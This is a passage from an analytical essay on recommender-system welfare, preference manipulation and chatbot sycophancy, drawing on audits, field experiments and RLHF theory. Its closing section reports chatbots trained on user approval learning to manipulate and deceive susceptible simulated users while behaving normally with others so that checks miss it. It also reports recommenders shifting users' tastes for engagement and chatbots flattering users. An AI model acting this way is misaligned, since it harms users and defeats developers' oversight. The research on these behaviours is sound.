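The chronological list already reflects a user's decisions about whom to follow, so differences between the lists come from the ranking. The table gives these differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
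|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

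One of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, since companies want people to return to their platforms. Readers did report more happiness (0.12 SD), but they also reported more anger (0.27 SD), sadness and anxiety.

Twitter's internal experiments showed that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. By the revealed-preference standard, users therefore preferred the algorithm. But when asked, they said they preferred its choices only slightly, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. What users did differed from what they said mainly on politics, where the ranking favoured anger most.

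Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who get what they say they want may therefore see more of what they already believe. The analysis was exploratory and limited by its small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

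The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and it was taken at a single point in time. Twitter's ranking also influences whom people follow and what they write, so over time it changes the chronological list too, which could make the true effect larger than the measured one. However, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

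The audit is also old, so its effect sizes may not describe the code that X published in August 2026. A more recent study of X users' stated values, which Stanford HAI described, supports the same conclusion.

### Leaving a platform, and wishing it away

If feeds make people worse off, people who leave them should feel better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, using two large randomised experiments before the 2020 American election. In each experiment, one group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. Relative to the controls, the people who stayed off for longer improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

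These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook result and women under 25 for the Instagram result, so the averages may combine larger effects on some people with none on others.

The finding that people felt slightly better after deactivating Facebook counts against the view that choices reveal welfare. If that view were right, we would expect people to feel worse without something they use every day. The finding does not refute the view, because mood is only part of how a life goes, and a person might accept slightly lower spirits in order to follow the news or keep up with cousins abroad. The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking, because people who deactivated Facebook lost the ranked feed along with friends' photographs, event invitations,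 adverts and, in those weeks, a good deal of campaigning. Losing any of these could have produced the change, and a chronological Facebook might have had the same effect on mood.

Other research has found that how much people value a platform depends on what everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. On the standard measure of welfare, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited their users. The total became negative once the economists counted the harm that a popular platform does to people who are not on it, such as being left out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, puts the sample at more than 1,000 American students and defines a "product market trap" as a case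 in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

Suppose a student would lose $50 worth of social life if she alone left TikTok, but would be $10 better off if TikTok vanished for everyone. She stays, and a company that infers her welfare from her behaviour will record a benefit of $50. Her choice is sensible and involves no lapse of self-control, but it only reflects her preference among the options open to her. She would most like TikTok to vanish for everyone, which no individual can choose.

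This weakens the revealed-preference defence in a way the two-selves model doesn't, because it applies even to a fully reflective user. But we can learn little about ranking from it either, because students could fall into the same trap on a platform that showed every post in chronological order.

### Surveys and hindsight

Much of this evidence relies on self-reports, which have their own faults. Someone may say in a survey that he wants documentaries because he would like to be the sort of person who watches them. Milli and colleagues dropped participants who failed attention checks, but could not rule out that people tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, so a platform could hardly rank every post by survey answers.

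These are good reasons not to replace one unreliable target with another, but weaker reasons to ignore surveys, because Kleinberg and colleagues propose a use for them that needs much less data. A platform can check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, and rely on engagement only where they do. It can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very hard to stop consuming, and users might welcome help with stopping.

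Another objection is that later regret isn't obviously a better guide to welfare than enjoyment at the time. Someone may enjoy an evening of videos but think it wasted the next morning. This is a reason not to assume that the reflective self is always right, and not to aim to minimise regret. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn against that aim, since a user who never opens the app has nothing to regret. In the example where content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to stop consuming, the user is best off with a little more than one unwanted item per session.

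Hindsight cannot explain all of the evidence, though. Some people decide to delete an app they use heavily before the session they want to avoid. Participants in the deactivation experiments reported how they felt, without judging whether they had wasted time. The students who wished that TikTok did not exist were not looking back on a particular evening either.

### The burden of steering a feed

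Feeds respond to what users do, so a person who dislikes what the algorithm offers can influence it by scrolling past and waiting for something better. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much patience this takes.

The model again has two selves, but with different roles. The reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm tracks what the user accepts, infers what kind of user she is, and recommends whatever it predicts will hold her longest. Shirali's example is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. To get calm music, she has to reject the singer's songs when they are recommended. Each time, she gives up a song she would have liked somewhat, and the benefit comes only later.

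If the calm music is worth r(b) to her and the singer is worth r(a), steering is worthwhile only if she takes into account more than r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)) future recommendations. If the calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she must look more than twenty ahead. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer. This threshold applies when enough other listeners prefer the singer to make the singer the default. If enough people want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start.

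An easy way to signal disinterest, such as X's "not interested" option, lowers the required horizon. Suppose the platform adds a button that takes the listener 1 unit of effort to press, and that the singer holds her attention twice as long as the calm music does. By Shirali's formula, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button helps least against the content that holds her attention longest. If the singer held it ten times as long as the calm music, even a button that took half a unit of effort would lower the horizon only to about 4.9.

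The claim that users can steer their feeds is therefore true of some users. In the model, those who look far enough ahead get what they want after a limited sacrifice, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Yet critics worry most about people who find it hard to give up something now for a later benefit. Shirali also assumes that users know how much they value each item and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to guess how skipping a video will affect their recommendations, so steering a feed is probably harder in practice than in the model.

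### Measured gains from personalisation

Personalised recommendations have also produced measurable economic benefits. Uğurel and Yabe summarise a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who compared personalised rankings with a uniform bestseller list. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, although some people gained much more than others. The overall gain fits the theorem about content that is not very moreish, since people choosing something to buy usually have a reason to stop and think.

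A personalised list can be better for customers than a list of bestsellers but worse than another list the company could have shown. *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems*, a thesis, simulated seven ways of recommending films, and the version that maximised profit gave consumers 8% less surplus than the versions built to serve them. This figure comes from a simulation and may not carry over to actual shops.

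Consumer surplus is also limited as evidence here, because economists usually estimate it from what people choose or are willing to pay. They therefore assume that people's choices reveal what is good for them, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is fair for someone comparing fridges but doubtful for someone still scrolling at one in the morning. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, the standard measure showed a positive consumer surplus for both TikTok and Instagram, even though many of the students taking part would have preferred a world without them.

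## Recommendations that change preferences, and when this is manipulation

The students who wished TikTok away knew what they wanted, but recommendations can change what people want, because what people see affects what they come to like. Someone may grow to love a style of music after hearing it every day, or start to look for angry political posts after reading them regularly. A system designed to satisfy people's preferences can therefore partly determine what those preferences are.

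### How a longer horizon rewards changing the user

Suppose a feed can show a user either documentaries or political outrage. Documentaries produce 0.5 units of engagement per period. Outrage produces only 0.2 at first, because she doesn't much like it, but after one period she develops a taste for it and it produces 0.9.

| Feed | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
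| Outrage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

An optimiser that maximises engagement over one period shows documentaries every time. One that maximises it over three periods shows outrage, because outrage yields 0.3 less engagement than documentaries in the first period but 0.4 more in each later one. Even over two periods, outrage yields more in total (1.1 against 1.0). Nobody at the company has to intend this. The objective only adds up engagement, and the user's taste affects engagement much as the time of day does, except that the system can change her taste.

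Three periods of outrage are worth only 0.6 to her under her original preferences, compared with 1.5 for the documentaries. The outrage is worth 2.7 under the preferences she ends up with, and the documentaries are still worth 1.5 if she likes them as much as before. If a researcher asks her after the third period whether the feed suits her, she can honestly say yes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that one taste can be more profitable than another because there may be more content to satisfy it, or because people who hold it strongly may engage more than people with mild tastes. Recommenders have traditionally optimised for users' immediate responses, but YouTube, Meta and others have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise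 its total reward over many steps.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result about users who can have either of two sets of preferences and cannot return to the first once the system has moved them to the second. If long-run average engagement is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing the user's preferences is always the best policy over a long enough horizon. The outrage feed meets this condition because average engagement is 0.9 after the change and at most 0.5 without it.

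Keeping the horizon short does not prevent clickbait, a form of influence that is rewarded as soon as the user clicks. A user who finds the article disappointing trusts the feed less from then on, but a system that looks only one step ahead will show her more clickbait anyway. Avoiding this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An optimiser with a short horizon does not account for what it could gain by changing people or lose by disappointing them, so the right length depends on which danger is greater on a particular service.

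### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies should predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Their method trains a model to infer how people's tastes changed, using records of what an older system showed them and what they chose. The company can then test the new recommender on simulated users and see how their tastes change.

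It also needs a way to tell which shifts are worrying. The researchers name a few "safe" shifts and treat anything far from these as suspect, without trying to define a good shift. One benchmark is the user's initial preferences. Another is what they call natural preference shifts, or how her tastes would have developed under random recommendations. The method estimates how much she would have valued the items she chose under the new recommender if her preferences had matched each benchmark, and adds those two values to engagement.

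If the user's taste in the three-period example would not have changed by itself, the two benchmarks coincide. Outrage then scores 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 and documentaries score 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the optimiser shows documentaries. This result depends on the weights, because with only one benchmark in the sum, the optimiser would again show outrage on any horizon longer than seven periods.

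Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested this in a simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and every user started near 130°. They used a model from economics in which users drift towards tastes that would increase their enjoyment of the content they expect to see, while still giving some weight to their current tastes. Users with tastes around 80°, and especially around 270°, chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers generated 10,000 sequences of ten choices each and used three quarters of them to train the model that predicts preference shifts.

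| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by gathering users' tastes in one region of the circle, where users happily chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-horizon recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite side.

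The penalised systems' high sums are unsurprising, since the researchers trained them to maximise that sum. The loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, which the paper calls a slight expense, but a company that depends on advertising would disagree. For a platform that still uses a short horizon, the fairer comparison is between 5.71 and 5.28, a loss of about 8%.

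These results depend on perfect knowledge of how tastes change. The researchers also trained recommenders using only what their model had learned from the records. Of these, the penalised recommender had a true score of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. An auditor with such a model would have identified the worse recommender but badly underestimated how much worse it was.

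The researchers chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. The same caution applies to a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple system learned to polarise its users, because they built in the assumption that opposing views push people further apart. Sparr (2022) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, and says that the thesis does not prove that such tampering is happening or is even possible with current methods.

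### Whose preferences should count

If we penalise a system for moving people away from their old tastes, we assume that those tastes deserve some authority. Carroll and colleagues examined this assumption in 2024 by comparing eight objectives for a system whose users' tastes can change. The table applies each objective to the three-period example, where we again assume that the user's taste would not have changed by itself.

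| Objective | Preferences that count | Feed it selects | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Outrage | Rewards changing her whenever new tastes are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Outrage | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Documentaries | Can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
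| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the system | Documentaries | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural course alone | Documentaries | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one step ahead | Documentaries | Limits what the system can do and still rewards clickbait |
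| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may fare worse than without the system | Depends on the baseline | Often permits only inaction |

Standard engagement ranking with a long horizon is closest to the first row, and the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closest to the second.

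A system that serves a person's initial preferences will keep serving them even after the person changes, though these preferences may look like a safe choice. The paper illustrates this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. The system encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when a system first records his preferences, serving those preferences means showing him more conspiracy theories and drawing him back if he drifts away.

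The paper's own proposal, in the last row of the table, allows a system to influence people only if they end up at least as well off as they would be without it, judged by every set of preferences they could have. In the example, this rule excludes the outrage feed if she would otherwise have watched documentaries, but not if she would have watched nothing, because both feeds are then improvements by either set of tastes. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline is hard to determine in practice.

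Suppose the example involved opera instead of outrage, with the same numbers. A man finds opera dull on the first evening, when it is worth 0.2 to him, but by the second it is worth 0.9. Every objective in the table gives the same result as before, so the four that rule out recommending outrage to the first user also rule out recommending opera to this one. A rule based only on these numbers therefore cannot allow the opera and forbid the outrage. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, some of which become attractive when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. They conclude that designers must either confine themselves to influence that nobody could object to or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable. They do not think this makes the problem hopeless, since people often manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose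 preferences count.

### What experiments on real feeds have found

The best recent field evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of starting and stopping the algorithm separately. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

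| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between camps | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. An index of all the questions about policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

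A browser extension recorded the first hundred posts in each feed for some of the participants. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one, where liberal posts were still almost twice as common. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed) and more by political activists.

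People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. They would still see those accounts in a chronological feed, which may explain why switching the algorithm off changed nothing. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds afterwards than those who didn't switch.

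This asymmetry casts doubt on how people have read earlier null results. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes, although people used the platforms less. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that neither showing people fewer like-minded sources nor removing reshared posts reduced polarisation. All these experiments removed ranking or content from the feeds of people who had already used the algorithm for years. If the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts they follow, such experiments would not detect it.

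They may also have found no effect because any effect was small. Gauthier and colleagues report no effect on partisanship or hostility in either direction, and they cite studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. The people whose opinions shifted on X had previously chosen the chronological feed, which takes some effort. They were older and better educated than the others. The result held after adjustment for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a liking for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to show reliably who was most affected.

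The experiment is good evidence that a real recommender changed some people's opinions, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism in the three-period example. Opinions about Ukraine are not tastes in content, though a decision to follow an activist comes closer to one. More importantly, the experiment didn't test whether X's system had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. The weights X has since published apply to predicted reactions to single posts. If the 2023 version worked similarly, the political shift was probably a by-product of showing people whatever drew the most reactions.

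Exposure to content doesn't always make people want more of it. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers encouraged young American adults to follow five assigned creators from August to December 2024. This did not significantly change the political mix of the other content they consumed on social media, though the experiment tested creators, not a ranking algorithm. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old who saw posts about school proms every time she refreshed her feed. The teenager told Weinstein that the posts hadn't really changed how she felt about prom and she was just sick of seeing them.

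### When an influence wrongs someone

Changing what people want is not wrong in itself, and good teachers do it as part of their work. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested several ways to distinguish the objectionable cases.

Brown uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things, and second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents wants to go to work each morning, at least enough to go, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. On this view, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they want to have, and an influence goes wrong when it strengthens a desire they reject.

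There is evidence that many people are at odds with themselves in this way about their phones. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78% set binding ones and kept them until the end of the experiment, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They probably would not have done this if they had endorsed all the time they had been spending.

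Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design", because they rely on behaviour that cannot reveal such desires. This goes a little too far, because a recommender without information about a person's second-order desires may still serve those desires well if the person's habits and ideals happen to agree. The harm falls on people whose habits and ideals conflict, like the users in the two-selves model whose impulses keep a session going.

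In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, a definition that helps to distinguish it from coercion and deception. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he had written that manipulation "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. The newer wording seems better, because soft music in a restaurant doesn't appeal to anyone's powers of deliberation, but it would be strange to say that it disrespects them. Sunstein told the Harvard Gazette that manipulators exploit a lack of information or biases such as short-term thinking, unrealistic optimism and limited attention. He also said that he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a new book on constitutional law.

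In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein objects to manipulation because it deprives people of agency and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about their lives. The second objection applies even to a platform that has ten years of a user's viewing history, most of which she has forgotten. The history records her habits, but she is still better placed to know what she is trying to do with her life. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), however, Sunstein warns that a general legal right could be vague and too broad, and suggests starting with bans on the worst practices.

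Scholars disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it must, and Brown recounts their example of a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company could work out when young people felt stressed or defeated. An advertiser who used this would rely on teenagers not knowing why they were seeing a particular advert at that moment. Benn and Lazar reject the requirement, and they seem to be right, because a gambler can know exactly how a slot machine keeps him playing and still be unable to stop.

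A third approach is to ask people how they want to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) defines a meta-preference as a preference about another preference. Someone may enjoy a film but wish he didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from their own reading but resent the same change if an advertiser caused it.

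On this basis, Ashton and Franklin criticise the 2022 proposal to penalise shifts away from "natural" preferences. They find the reasoning promising but argue that a random set of recommendations is a strange standard for what is natural, and that the penalty discourages shifts the user would welcome. They propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred, for example that she loves 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

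This would give the user's own view more weight than any of the penalties do, but the system would have to know how an item will change a particular person. Carroll and his colleagues managed to predict that only for simulated people whose psychology they had written themselves. Many users also ignore the controls they already have. A deeper problem, raised by Ashton and Franklin, is that a recommender might change the meta-preferences first and then obtain sincere consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but say that nobody knows how easily a system could shift them.

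### Testing the accounts on four users

Weinstein also describes a high-school gamer whose feed mixed games and film clips with adverts for sports betting and online gambling. If he grows up to bet every week and wishes he didn't, the feed has strengthened a desire he disowns, exploited his optimism and changed him in a way he would have refused, so it is objectionable on all three accounts. If he bets just as much but is content, he has no inner conflict under Frankfurt's test and no meta-preference for the feed to violate. On Sunstein's account, the feed can still be objectionable if it kept him betting by exploiting his poor grasp of the odds. This seems the better answer, since his contentment may depend on a mistake about how much he is likely to lose.

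An exercise app changes preferences too. A woman who dislikes running but wishes she liked it installs one, and three months later she looks forward to her run. Her second-order desires and her meta-preferences both favour the change. Whether the app manipulated her depends on how it changed her. If it showed her how she was progressing and suggested a shorter route on wet days, it left her to decide. If it invented a rival who was always about to overtake her, it deceived her. A warning at midnight that she is about to lose a ninety-day streak is harder to judge, because it exploits her dislike of losing things. She might well accept the warnings if the app had explained them when she signed up, but her agreement to the goal doesn't cover every means of reaching it.

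The man who acquires a taste for opera is a harder case. Suppose a music service adds one aria a day to his playlists. At the start, he has no view about whether he ought to like opera, so he has no second-order desire for the service to satisfy or frustrate. He later endorses his new taste, but that doesn't show the change was legitimate, since Bob also endorses his conspiracy theories. A strict rule of prior consent would imply that the service wronged him, and that so did any radio presenter who played him unfamiliar music.

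What separates the opera lover from Bob, I would suggest on Sunstein's behalf, is how each preference formed.

The opera listener came to like opera by listening to it, he could skip any track, and he can still change his mind. Bob's new preference depends on false beliefs, some of which lead him to distrust anyone who might correct them. The outrage feed falls between these cases, because a reader may come to enjoy angry posts because they are funny and well argued, or because they have convinced her that her neighbours hate her.

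The last user tells her video app to make her less interested in celebrity gossip, and not to explain how, because knowing would spoil the effect. The app's influence is hidden at her own request, which is a good reason not to define all hidden influence as manipulation. A month later she asks for the gossip after all, and the app has to choose between her two requests. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem with Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. The assistant must either override what she is asking for now or fail her at the one moment for which she wanted its help. An app could reduce the problem by settling in advance how the user may cancel, for example by asking twice, a day apart. This would give her earlier plan some weight while leaving the final decision to her.

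### Learning about oneself from a feed

A recommender can change people in ways they could not have requested beforehand. Streaming suggestions led the journalist Ellie House to realise that she was bisexual, and she had no earlier wish for the system to follow. Penalising departures from her initial tastes would have discouraged the suggestions that helped her.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people "listening to algorithms" about their own minds, because it is up to each person to decide what they believe and want. Brown replies that this objection applies only to someone who accepts the algorithm's output without reflection. House did reflect, as she might have after a friend's remark.

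Users usually can't get an explanation for what appears in their feed, as they usually could for a friend's remark. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, in which case she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she never had. Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations more specific than "users like you", because Farah needs to know whether that phrase refers to her behaviour or her postcode. Engineers cannot yet give reliable explanations of this kind for the most complex systems.

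Brown also sees a conflict between self-discovery and giving users more control. If Spotify had asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would probably not have asked for the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests including the system's guess in the question, by telling her that she often plays music popular with LGBTQ+ listeners and asking whether she would like more. This would keep the chance of discovery and let her decide, although she might not want her family to see the question on a shared television.

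## Chatbot advice trained on user approval

Feeds learn mainly from what users do, while chatbots learn mainly from which answers raters prefer. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with the user, training can make a chatbot habitually agree, including when it gives advice on personal matters such as whether to apologise to a sister.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when training on ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief, which the chatbot can either agree with or correct. In their idealised version of training, the optimiser multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score from the preference model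 and β measures how hard the developers optimise. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Agreement becomes more frequent if the average value of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. The preference model will then score agreeing answers about 0.41 higher than corrections. The table compares this with the case in which raters choose the correction 60% of the time.

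| Optimisation strength (β) | Agreement when raters lean towards it | Agreement when raters lean towards correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

In each case raters choose the less popular answer 40% of the time, but a heavily optimised chatbot learns to give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even when the difference in score is small. The result also depends on how the chatbot behaves before optimisation. One that knows the facts well enough to agree only once in a thousand answers would still agree less than 1% of the time at a strength of 5.

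Developers cannot predict whether training will make a chatbot more agreeable just by counting how often raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. In nine pairs out of ten, they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. In the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Preference models base the difference between two answers' scores on the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the tenth pair outweighs the other nine together and corrections score higher on average. Strong optimisation can still make the chatbot more agreeable if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores, much as Facebook's penalties failed to hold back a few posts with enormous scores.

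Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. To measure how often preference models learn this bias, Shapira and colleagues added an incorrect hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

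The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the preference model favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This supports the theory and shows that preference models favoured correction on most of these questions. But these questions had known answers, whereas raters cannot look up whether someone should forgive a friend.

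A developer can counter the bias by subtracting points from answers that agree with the user. In the example, subtracting 0.41 would return the chatbot to 20% agreement, however hard the developer optimises. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they have not tested their version in practice. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a chatbot can endorse a view without saying so, by choosing which facts to mention.

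### When users are the raters

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that share it. They do not test this conjecture, but it would apply to chatbots' thumbs-up buttons, which let users rate the answers to their own questions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme form of training on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to get it through manipulation. Even when only a small share of the simulated users were susceptible, a chatbot could learn to target them and behave normally with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations might have seen nothing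 wrong. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users in a trial had liked it. Because the company changed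 several things at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

### Advice about conflicts with other people

The best evidence on how sycophantic advice affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how often eleven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used a language model to classify the answers and checked it against human judgements.

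On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the chatbots' average was 48 percentage points higher. A second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a third set, of statements about lying, forgery and other harmful or irresponsible acts, the chatbots endorsed the act 47% of the time.

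The paper's headline claim that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans" therefore appears to mean 49 percentage points. The rates also leave out answers that took no explicit side. For a typical chatbot, only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions entered the calculation, so the endorsement rate of nearly nine in ten applies only to those 885. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts where the community sided against the poster. Any disagreement with the community therefore counted as excessive approval, but the average chatbot still did only about as well as a coin toss would have.

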